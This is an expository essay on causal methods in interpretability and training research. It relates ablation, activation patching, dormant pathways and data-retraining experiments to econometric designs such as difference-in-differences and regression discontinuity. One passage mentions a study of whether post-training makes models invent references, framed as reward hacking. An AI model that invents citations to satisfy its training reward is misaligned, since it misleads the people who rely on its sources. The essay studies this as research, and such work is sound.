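The formula sometimes counts self-repair where no component has taken over the ablated one's function. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. If x is 10, the pair adds 3. Ablating the earlier component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3 although the direct effect was 10. The formula counts the other 7 as self-repair.

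Rescaling can have a similar effect. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after the ablation, and no later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

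If the original logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2 percent change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to withstand its removal, which would make ablation least reliable for the most important components. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search for circuits, because it only requires sorting components into important and unimportant. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate would seldom change which ones a researcher includes. This defense is reasonable, although it fails for heads whose removal the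 network fully compensates for. It doesn't justify treating the size of an ablation's effect as a measure of what a component contributes.

People also adjust to policies. If a school district enlarges its classes and worried parents hire tutors, test scores may hardly fall. The district needs to know about that small fall when it sets class sizes, but the fall understates how much pupils had been learning from their teachers' attention. An ablation shows what happens without a component, but it may likewise understate what the component normally does, because later components can compensate. An economist can't forbid tutoring to separate its effect from that of larger classes, whereas an interpretability researcher can hold every later component at its original output and run the model again. Parents respond because they have noticed a change and expect it to matter, and they may respond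 differently next time. A network's response follows from fixed arithmetic, so the same ablation on the same prompt always produces the same response.

### Interactions between components

Holding the later components fixed measures a head's effect in one setting. The effect might differ if another head had also changed, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* explains why patching one head at a time often can't reveal this.

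Suppose that head A outputs 1 on the original prompt, and that head B outputs twice whatever A does unless the researcher overwrites it. Two rival explanations of the score are

Explanation 1: score = A + B

Explanation 2: score = A + B + (A − 1)(B − 2A)

| Intervention | A | B | Score under explanation 1 | Score under explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
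| Set B to 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Set A to 3 and B to 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

When the researcher patches only A, head B recomputes its output and B − 2A is zero, and when the researcher patches only B, A − 1 is zero. The extra term is therefore zero in every single-head patch, and only patching both heads together reveals it.

The paper calculates how much single patches leave undetermined when heads respond to one another linearly, as they do here, and the score is a cubic polynomial of their outputs. With two heads, the polynomial has 10 coefficients. Single patches determine only 7 quantities: the score in the intact model and three more for each head. That leaves 3 undetermined, or 30 percent. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and single patches determine 16, leaving 71.4 percent undetermined.

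Real connections are rarely linear. When one head affects another through softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, no polynomial term is completely hidden from single patches. The researchers checked 185 runs, each on a pair of attention layers in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B. Single patches always had some sensitivity to a cubic interaction, but often very little. In 171 runs, patching both layers together would have made the interaction predicted by the connection between them more than ten times as visible, in mean square. These figures show how well each kind of experiment could detect such an interaction, not that one exists. The researchers chose this analysis after inspecting the data.

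To look for an actual interaction, they returned to GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect objects, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. They measured the effect of changing the name mover's output both before and after changing the S-inhibition head:

interaction = (score with both changed − score with only A changed) − (score with only B changed − score with neither changed)

In "only A changed", the researcher holds B at its original output. In the median run, the interaction was 2.62 percent of the name mover's typical effect. A researcher who had measured the name mover by itself could therefore usually reuse that result with little error after changing the S-inhibition head, although the largest interaction in a typical run was 17.4 percent. A cubic model fitted to single patches predicted the interactions far worse than assuming there were none, typically missing by 7.45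 logits compared with 0.010.

A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts again found small interactions. But the researchers call the whole result exploratory because they had chosen their thresholds for "small" after seeing the first results, and because a planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive. Most of those heads' interactions were too close to rounding error. The result is also narrow because S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and the experiment removed that influence by overwriting the name movers' outputs.

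The formula for the interaction has the same form as Card and Krueger's comparison of New Jersey and Pennsylvania. That comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new law the effects of state and time would have added together, so any departure from addition is the effect of the law. In the network, the researcher makes both changes, and the departure directly measures how they interact. Economists can also vary two treatments at once, as in the lending experiment that randomized both the offered interest rate and the rate borrowers paid, but each extra combination requires more borrowers. In a network, it requires only a couple of extra runs.

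### States that no prompt produces

Interventions can also create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose a layer has two activations and its natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. A researcher keeps the first activation from the state (1, 0) and patches in the second from the state (0, 1). Both states are natural, but the result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the center, outside the circle.

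Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention each push language models away from their natural states. Some departures are harmless because the rest of the network ignores them. Others may activate parts of the network that are inactive on every real input. In their example, a network assigns an input to class A if the outputs of a three-unit layer sum to more than 0, and to class B otherwise. To turn a B into an A, the researcher adds the average difference between the two classes' activations in the layer below.

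| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, type 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, type 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either type | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, type 1, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, type 2, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds on both altered inputs, in that the network now assigns them to class A. For type 1, however, this result comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active on a real input, so it shows nothing about how the network normally recognizes class A.

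Researchers can't test every context, so they may also miss a harmful departure that has no effect on the prompts they try. Grant and colleagues extended their example so that the same intervention left the answer at class A in one context and changed it to an unintended third class in another.

They reduced the departures from natural states by training an intervention to keep its altered states close to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion weights, this did not make the intervention less accurate. They caution that smaller departures lower the risk but don't remove it, and they had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

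Economists face a version of this problem when a treated group includes people unlike anyone in the comparison group. Imbens and Xu removed such people from LaLonde's data because an estimate for them would rely on extrapolation. A neural network computes an output from any state, however unusual, so an interpretability researcher extrapolates only when taking that output as evidence of how the network works in its ordinary states.

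### Dormant pathways

Searching for an effective intervention can make this problem worse. Researchers often suspect that a network represents a concept as a direction, a fixed mixture of many neurons' activations. A method called distributed alignment search uses optimization to find the direction that best changes the answer when patched. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues showed that an effective direction can combine two sets of neurons that play no part in producing the answer in ordinary runs.

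A network with three neurons, modeled on their example, shows how. Neuron 1 copies the input, but nothing uses its output. Neuron 2 is always 0. Neuron 3 copies the input and passes it on:

output = 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3

An input of 1 gives activations of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. The researcher patches only the equal mixture of neurons 1 and 2 from the run on 5 into the run on 1. Their sum is 4 higher in the run on 5, and the patch divides that increase equally between them. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

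The patch changes the output exactly as if the input had been 5, although neither neuron affects the output in any normal run. Patching both neurons completely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in a language model on the task with Mary and John. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching one direction within a layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8 percent.

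To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patching only what remains. In the example, this leaves only neuron 2, which is 0 in both runs, so patching it does nothing and the apparent success disappears. If the effect persists, the direction is more likely to be genuine.

A dormant pathway resembles a violated exclusion restriction, which the draft lottery study would have if draft numbers also affected men's earnings by keeping some of them in college. A patch shows how a network uses a concept only if it changes the output through the route the network normally uses for that concept. Exact control over the activations does not rule out this problem, just as random draft numbers did not rule it out in the lottery study. But college would have affected men's earnings even if no economist had studied the lottery,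 whereas a dormant pathway has no effect until a researcher activates it.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful, and disputed how often misleading cases arise in practice. Patching a direction can have a much larger effect than patching everything at the same place, but that gap doesn't settle whether the effect is misleading. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than the full patch.

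In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted dormant pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. The distance between an altered state and the natural ones was a poor warning that an intervention had worked through a planted pathway. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce states closer to natural ones than interventions that succeeded through the model's own mechanism.

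Liu and Chen's own test repeats an intervention while keeping each neuron later in the network within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer. If the model's preference for the answer then weakens a lot, the intervention probably relied on abnormal activity. They scored the test by how often it would rate a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, with 50 percent expected by chance. When the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, the average scores were between 82 and 100 percent. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, they fell to between 39 and 70 percent on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better on some of these cases but not all.

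The study also supports the worry about optimization. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the pronoun task in models with the more detectable kinds of pathway, between 81 and 100 percent of the search's successes depended mostly on the planted pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing abnormal activity later in the network reduced that share from nearly all successes to less than 5 percent.

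Liu and Chen's results from unmodified models give Wu and colleagues some support. At most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The main exception came when Liu and Chen blocked the search from the direction it would normally have found and from one or a few of the layer's main directions of variation. About 30 percent of the remaining successes then looked suspicious on a subject-verb agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B. The 0.8 percent figure is only partly reassuring, because the same test caught at most 2.6 percent of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its normal range.

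### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Even a sound measurement of where a network uses information may not show where to change it. Causal tracing by Kevin Meng and colleagues had pointed to the early-middle layers. They also developed ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights in one of these layers. ROME worked well, and the two results seemed to support each other.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, tested whether edits work better in the layers where causal tracing locates a fact. An edit's success was essentially unrelated to that location. Edits within layers 4 to 9 could succeed even when tracing located the fact elsewhere. The result held for other ways of locating and editing facts, and across several models and datasets. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to locate information, but not a way to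 choose which layer to edit.

Causal tracing restores an activation during one run, while an edit changes weights that the model uses in every run. An edit in an early layer may work even if the old information came from elsewhere, because the edit can add new information to the running total, which later layers carry to the output.

Other findings have weakened both halves of the original argument. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the early-middle layers depends largely on the use of noise. Joshi and colleagues cite 2023 work by Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues in which edited models returned to the old fact when given a rephrased prompt. An edit that fails on a paraphrase still changes the answer to the original prompt, but it is weak evidence that the researcher found where the model stores the fact.

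### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity a claim is about, which interventions would measure it, and which other explanations would fit the same evidence. The table applies this to their example of a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A program can predict refusal from one layer's activations | Information that predicts refusal is available at that layer | The model uses this information to refuse |
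| Changing those activations alters how often the model refuses a set of prompts | This change affects refusal on these prompts | This is the model's only way of refusing, or the change will work on new types of prompt |
| The model complied with one harmful prompt, and a specific change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The change would work on other prompts |

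Researchers often word their claims more strongly than this. Joshi and colleagues used language models to classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and in 53.5 percent of them the wording could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supported. A common example was calling some components "the circuit" after a patching experiment, which shows that those components can affect the behavior but not whether other components could also produce it. The figure falls to 47 percent if the count excludes claims that rely only on conventional phrases like this. Joshi and colleagues stress that a strongly worded finding may still be correct.

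They are most skeptical of counterfactual claims about a single run. Suppose a model continued "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Would it have answered "Rome" if its layer 5 activations had come from "The Colosseum is in"? Following Pearl, they divide this question into three steps: inferring the background conditions behind the original run, changing the activations, and working out what would follow under the same conditions. They argue that patching performs only the second step, because the other two require a model of how the hidden variables interact.

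But when a claim is about specific activations, the network itself is that model. McGrath and colleagues treat the prompt as the only background condition, since known calculations determine every activation from it. Apart from any random draws used to pick tokens, there is nothing left to infer, so we can answer the question by rerunning the network with the new layer 5.

The objection is stronger when the researcher has to decide what else may change. In the earlier example with a backup head, the score without head A stays at 4 if head B can respond, but falls to 0 if the researcher holds B at its original output of 0. Each rerun correctly answers a different question, and "Would the score have fallen without head A?" could mean either one.

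Claims about concepts are even harder to test, such as the claim that a model would have refused a request if it had represented the request as dangerous. A researcher might find two directions that each produce a refusal when patched. One might be the direction the model normally uses to represent danger, while the other works through a dormant pathway. Rerunning the prompt with each patch shows exactly what the patch does, but not which direction, if either, represents danger. To determine that, the researcher needs evidence from unaltered runs, such as whether activity along the direction differs between dangerous requests and harmless ones with similar wording, and whether later layers use that difference when the model refuses.

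## Experiments on training, where economists' designs carry over

Researchers who study training are back in the economist's position, because a large training run usually happens only once. The largest model in Pythia, a family of eight models for research, has 12 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens in one order, with one tokenizer, so researchers can't compare it with the model that a different order or tokenizer would have produced.

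Commercial models can be even harder to study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, makes models invent more references. Companies usually offer only the post-trained version, so the study uses open models whose developers published a copy after each stage, which allows it to compare the same model before and after. But the copies come from only two base models and two post-training recipes, so the evidence is limited in the same way as a policy study of two states.

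### What a model retains from a text

In their study of memorization, Lesci and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to the Pythia models. Their estimand is an average over the texts that a model trained on at step g:

τ(g, c) = E[Y(c, g) − Y(c, never)]

Here c is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Y(c, g) is the log-probability that this copy assigns to a text if the model was trained on that text at step g. Y(c, never) is the counterfactual log-probability if the text had been left out of training.

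One way to estimate the counterfactual is to compare texts the model trained on with held-back texts, which it never trained on, at checkpoint c. Training programs normally shuffle texts at random, so this comparison amounts to a randomized trial. But developers sometimes remove duplicates from only the training texts, which makes the groups different. Difference-in-differences removes any gap between the groups that existed just before step g. The numbers in this hypothetical example are average log-probabilities.

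| | Texts used at step g | Held-back texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before step g | −300 | −310 | 10 |
| At checkpoint c | −280 | −295 | 15 |
| Change | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The model improved by 15 even on texts it was not trained on, because it got better at predicting text in general. Memorization accounts for the other 5. A comparison at checkpoint c alone would have given an estimate of 15, three times the correct figure.

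The estimate relies on parallel trends, the assumption that the model's performance on the texts from step g would have improved as much as its performance on the held-back texts if it hadn't trained on either. This is easier to believe than it was for New Jersey, because the timing of each text in training was random. The method also assumes no anticipation, which means that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Employers can act on a law before it takes effect, but a network has no advance access to its next batch. An earlier copy of the same text could still improve the model's performance on it too soon, which is a good reason to use the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, as Lesci and colleagues did.

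Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers treated each stretch of 1,000 steps as one group and sampled 100 texts from each. They scored these texts, along with 2,000 texts held back from training, at 96 checkpoints covering the first pass through the data. Scoring a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so the scoring took less than half a percent of the computation used in the original training. Measuring the same effects directly would have taken 95 more training runs, each leaving out one group.

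Larger models memorized more text and retained it longer. The smallest, with 70 million weights, showed no lasting memorization. In the others, the average effect of a text leveled off about 25,000 steps after the model was trained on it. Texts had the largest immediate effect early in training, when the learning rate (the size of each step) was high, but many of them left no detectable trace by the end of the first pass. Memorization was strongest for the final texts. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large steps overwrite earlier learning, and they advise placing texts that developers don't want memorized near the beginning.

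The random order supports their conclusion about position, at least under Pythia's learning-rate schedule. The learning rate and the position change together within any one run, so separating their effects would take runs with different schedules. Pythia's creators had reported that position made no difference to memorization. Lesci and colleagues attribute the conflict to different measures and statistical methods.

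### The edge of the vocabulary

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and its vocabulary lists the tokens it can use. If "hello" is on the list, the model predicts it as a single token. If not, the tokenizer might split it into "he" and "llo", and the model has to predict both. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimated how much including a string of characters in the vocabulary changes the probability that a trained model gives to that string.

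Strings get into the vocabulary largely because they are common, so frequency is a confounder. Testing both versions of "hello" on the same model doesn't solve the problem, because the model has trained on only one of them.

The usual methods build a language model's vocabulary one entry at a time. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighboring entries, adds the combination as a new entry, and repeats until it has made a preset number of additions. If researchers let it run past that number, they get a ranked list of the strings that narrowly missed the vocabulary. The 31,990th and 32,010th strings are about equally common, but with a cutoff of 32,000, only the first enters the vocabulary. This is a regression discontinuity, like the Israeli limit on class size. The cutoff is arbitrary because developers set it in advance, without regard to how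 well the model will predict the strings near it. There is also no self-selection across the cutoff, unlike in Chile, where wealthier families crossed the class-size cutoff by choosing schools.

Lesci and colleagues fitted

average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × (1 if in the vocabulary, 0 if not)

to a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff, with f a straight line. The number ψ is the jump at the cutoff. In a model with 57 million weights, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those just outside. The difference of 2.88 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, means that a place in the vocabulary makes a string e^2.88, or more than 17 times, as likely. With 850 million weights the effect was about 1 nat, or 2.7 times, and it was similar with 340 million.

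The estimate was unstable in windows of fewer than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. More flexible curves produced similar estimates, as did WordPiece, another way of building a vocabulary, with an effect of 2.51 nats in small models.

In a perfect model the effect would be zero, because splitting a text into tokens differently doesn't change how likely the text is. In an untrained model that considers all 32,000 tokens equally likely, each extra token adds ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats, to the loss. In the small model, the effect fell sharply over the first 2,000 training steps, then slowly grew over the remaining 48,000.

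These results apply to strings near the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues think they extend further, since log-probability hardly changed with rank inside the window. This is doubtful, because they also found a smaller effect with a vocabulary of 8,000, where the strings at the cutoff are more common. The effect on very common words may be smaller still.

They also had to train their own tokenizers and models, because developers don't usually publish the list of strings that just missed the cutoff. Researchers who train their own models could instead run a randomized trial, choosing at random which of the few thousand strings nearest the cutoff enter the vocabulary. A single training run would then compare thousands of strings without any assumption about the shape of f. The randomization would need some care, because the method builds later vocabulary entries out of earlier ones.

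### Rewriting part of the data

The most direct way to learn how training data affects a model is to change the data and train again. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) explains why this is better than comparing datasets that already differ. In its experiments on artificial languages, a language's rules affect both what appears in the training data and how the model scores on the test, so they can confound the comparison. Enforcing a property of the data, while drawing the languages as before, removes this confounding.

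*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) called such retraining "highly impractical" for language models and estimated effects for 32 models without it. Yanai Elazar, who worked on that study, later helped develop a cheaper kind of retraining. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, start from a checkpoint instead of from scratch:

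1. Find questions that the model learned to answer between one checkpoint and the next.
2. Find the documents from that stretch of training that seem relevant to those questions.
3. Replace those documents, return to the earlier checkpoint, and train through the stretch again.

The researchers retrained the open OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights for 500 and 150 steps, respectively. In one experiment, they replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", which made up at most 4.7 percent of the total. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half, between 17 and 44 percent of the total, stopped the learning completely. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the models had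 not become worse at everything.

Rerunning the same steps on the same data gave different results, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to noise from dividing the work among several processors. The noise matters because they chose only questions that the original run had answered correctly at the later checkpoint, so that run's accuracy was 100 percent by construction. The table gives average accuracy over three reruns, in percent, for three sets of multiple-choice questions. They used a keyword search to pick the documents to replace.

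| Questions and model | Original run | Reruns on the same data | Reruns with documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 billion weights | 100 | 89.8 | 76.0 |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 100 | 84.8 | 46.8 |
| OpenBookQA, 1 billion | 100 | 88.7 | 70.2 |
| OpenBookQA, 7 billion | 100 | 78.0 | 65.3 |
| SciQ, 1 billion | 100 | 89.8 | 48.3 |
| SciQ, 7 billion | 100 | 80.6 | 50.6 |

For OpenBookQA and the larger model, accuracy in the altered run is 35 points lower than in the original run, but a rerun on the original data also lowers it by 22 points. Comparing LaLonde's trainees before and after the program would similarly overstate their gains, because their low earnings would have partly recovered without it. Nadkarni and colleagues avoided attributing the whole drop to the altered data by comparing the altered runs with reruns on the original data.

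Their method depends on finding the right documents. GPT-5 checked samples and judged that between 10 and 61 percent of the documents, depending on the questions and the search method, contained enough information to answer the question. A small effect may therefore mean that the search missed relevant documents. The experiments also cover only a short period near the start of training, and the model might have learned the same facts later in training.

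### How many runs, and at what cost

Researchers who train from scratch usually also vary the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two groups of models with 0.5 billion weights, using three seeds per group. The group averages differed by 7 to 12 times the standard deviation between seeds, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Detecting smaller effects takes more runs. With n seeds per group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations, or 0.82 when n is 3. An effect of one standard deviation would need eight seeds per group to reach twice its standard error.

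Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduce the cost by putting ten experiments into a single training run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8 percent of the tokens. Some changes added facts about fictional people and places, while others added the answers to benchmark questions. An existing model with nearly identical training served as the control. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point on questions whose answers appeared four times and by 19 points on those whose answers appeared 144 times.

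Running several experiments in one training run works only if the experiments don't affect one another. Economists make the same assumption when they treat one worker's job training as having no effect on another's job. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for such interactions with shorter training runs that continued from a checkpoint, and found the interactions negligible. They also reproduced the main conclusions of five earlier studies that had each used separate runs.

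One of those conclusions is that a common test of memorization can be misleading. The test counts a text as memorized if the model can complete it word for word, on the assumption that the model must have seen the text in training. In one experiment, the model exactly completed 74.4 percent of the test sequences, even though none had appeared in its training data in that form.

This run took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. It lasted 100,000 steps, 200 times as many as one of Nadkarni and colleagues' 500-step reruns of a similar model. A full run of Pythia's largest model took about 11 times as much computation, which is why researchers hope small models can stand in for large ones.

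The evidence is mixed on whether small models can predict effects in larger ones. In the memorization study, the pattern of memorization across training steps in a 410-million-weight model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-weight one. Models with 70 and 160 million weights were less useful, perhaps because their training had been unstable. But Lesci and colleagues measured this agreement with a correlation, which can be high even if the larger model memorizes far more, as it did. The effect of the vocabulary also fell by nearly two-thirds between 57 million and 850 million weights. Small models seem better at showing the direction or shape of an effect than its size.

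### Data mixtures as treatments

Developers also have to decide how much of each kind of data to use. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALMIX*, treat the mixture as a treatment with five parts: coding, following instructions, mathematics, knowledge and safety. They trained a model with 0.5 billion weights 512 times, each time with randomly chosen shares, and recorded its average score on a set of benchmarks. They then used double machine learning, a method from econometrics that first predicts both the score and the shares from features of the available data, such as its difficulty. It then relates what those predictions leave unexplained:

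score − predicted score ≈ θ(X) × (log share − predicted log share)

If θ(X) is positive for mathematics, a larger share of mathematics should raise the score when the available data have the features X.

Tang and colleagues drew the shares without looking at the data or the results, so there was no confounding to remove, as their own section on identification implies, although they present the adjustment as a way to remove it. The adjustment can reduce noise and let the best mixture depend on the data. They acknowledge that the causal interpretation would be weaker if earlier results had guided the choice of mixtures.

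When they applied what they had learned to a model with 7 billion weights, two versions of their method scored 61.8 and 62.3 on the benchmarks. A version that ignored the features of the data scored 61.3, and a mixture with equal shares scored 60.0. On benchmarks not used to choose the mixture, equal shares did best, with 49.6 against 49.1 and 48.0. Every run used the same seed, so it is unclear whether gaps this small exceed the variation between seeds.

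The 512 runs took an estimated 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations. That estimate seems to include only one of three passes through the examples, but even three times as many operations would be fewer than Bordt and Pawelczyk used in their single run. Experiments with hundreds of runs are feasible when the models are small and the training is short.

### Omitted variables and instruments

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, borrow a method for judging how wrong an adjustment could be. Suppose that a developer knows a model's error rate on one kind of text and wants to predict it on another. The usual approach gives more weight to familiar texts that resemble the new ones. It can adjust only for features that a program extracts from the text, and may miss the writer's intentions or the logic of a problem. The resulting bias has a limit:

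|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The data determine σ, which measures how poorly the recorded features predict the errors, and ν, which grows as the weights become more unequal. The researcher has to assume values for C_Y, C_D and ρ. C_Y and C_D describe how much the omitted variables would add to the predictions of the errors and to the weights, respectively, and ρ describes how closely those two additions are related. If σ is 0.4, ν is 1.2 and the product of C_Y, C_D and ρ is 0.2, the bias is at most about 0.10, so if the estimated error rate is 20 percent, the true rate could be as high as about 30 percent.

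Lin and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems and rewritten versions of them. The usual adjustment was too optimistic, especially when the rewriting had changed a problem's logic. The worst-case estimate matched the truth when they assumed the right strength for the omitted variables, but they found that strength by looking at the true results, which someone who needed the bound wouldn't have. They suggest hiding some recorded features and measuring the resulting bias, which gives a more reasoned range than a guess. The method improves on the sensitivity analysis Leamer proposed but, like his, supplies no new variation. It also concerns how a model will perform on new text, not how a training choice affected the model.

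Researchers have rarely used instrumental variables to study what happens inside a neural network or during its training. Most published work that combines the two uses networks to help with other studies. In *IV Co-Scientist* (2026), language models propose and criticize possible instruments, and in *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations* (2026), Dean, Fields and colleagues train a network to construct instruments from recorded data.

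Researchers use an instrument when they can't set a cause directly. Those who train a model can set its data directly, but not what it learns from the data, so the data can serve as an instrument for learning. Suppose that adding documents about randomly chosen facts raises the share of those facts that a model knows by 40 percentage points, and raises its accuracy on related questions by 10 points. If the documents help only by teaching those facts, then learning a fact because of the documents raises accuracy on the related questions by 10/0.4 = 25 points. That condition may fail, because a document about a fact may also contain the answer to a related question.

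### When a direct experiment is affordable

A researcher who can train a model rarely needs a natural experiment. By randomly assigning documents, vocabulary entries or data mixtures, they can answer the same questions with weaker assumptions, and one training run can include many such assignments. Regression discontinuity is the easiest design to give up, because a researcher who has to train a model to use it could randomize instead.

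Difference-in-differences is more useful, even in a planned experiment. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) compares standard models with "looped" ones, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly. It trains both kinds on text alone and on text with images, using three seeds for each. Adding images also changes the training text. Subtracting one kind's change in accuracy from the other's removes any effect of the new text that is the same for both, but not any difference in how they respond to it. The looped models also receive the input text differently, so the comparison can't show whether looping itself is responsible for any remaining difference.

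Economists' designs are most useful for studying a large model that already exists. Retraining it may cost too much, and even an exact repeat of the procedure would produce a somewhat different network. Experiments on a smaller model give results about that model instead. With saved checkpoints, the training data and a record of the data's order, researchers can use difference-in-differences to estimate what the existing model retained. Companies rarely publish all three for their best models, so outside researchers usually can't run the experiment or use difference-in-differences in its place.

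## Tests where the right answer is known

LaLonde could tell which econometric methods gave wrong answers because a randomized trial had already supplied the right one. Interpretability researchers need a similar check on conclusions such as "this head recognizes names" or "this group of neurons stores a fact." To find out how often a method leads to wrong conclusions, they need to test it on a system they already understand. They can build one, use a network that has learned nothing, or choose a network so small that they can list every explanation of what it does.

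### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors so accurately that a simulated copy could run the original games. Engineers know how these transistors form logic gates, how the gates form parts such as adders, and how those parts carry out instructions, so a good method should recover at least some of this.

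Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 was needed for some games but not others. Someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that it contained Donkey Kong transistors, a conclusion Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading." The transistors perform simple operations such as addition, so a completely different game might need the same ones.

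Each removal correctly showed whether a game would start without that transistor, but not what the transistor did. Other methods had similar trouble. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, an econometric test of whether the past values of one series help to predict another. It correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

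Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation, because starting a game involves many at once. Wang and colleagues did something like this by using pairs of prompts that differed only in the names they contained. The microprocessor result is therefore a stronger warning against ablating components to see which tasks fail than against activation patching, which Jonas and Kording did not try.

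### Planted circuits and features

A transformer with a known mechanism provides a closer test. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Tracr, which converts a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers therefore know what each component does. But these weights are much tidier than trained weights, so a method might work on them and fail on an ordinary model.

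In *InterpBench* (2024), Rohan Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to follow a known circuit. During training, they copied activations from one run to another and penalized the network if its output differed from what the intended program would have produced after the same change. They also penalized it if components outside the circuit affected the output.

When researchers know the true circuit, they can count a method's mistakes. Suppose the true circuit has 20 connections and a method returns 25, of which 15 are correct. The method has missed a quarter of the circuit, and 40 percent of the connections it returned are wrong. A faithfulness score might not reveal either problem.

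Aaron Mueller and colleagues included a model from InterpBench in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that also covers ordinary language models. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated effects from slopes, as attribution patching does, or used optimization to choose which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search was the best method for finding where a model represents a given variable, though dormant pathways can make its results misleading. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. Nobody knows the true circuits in the ordinary models, so most of these scores rank methods by an agreed measure without testing whether their answers are right.

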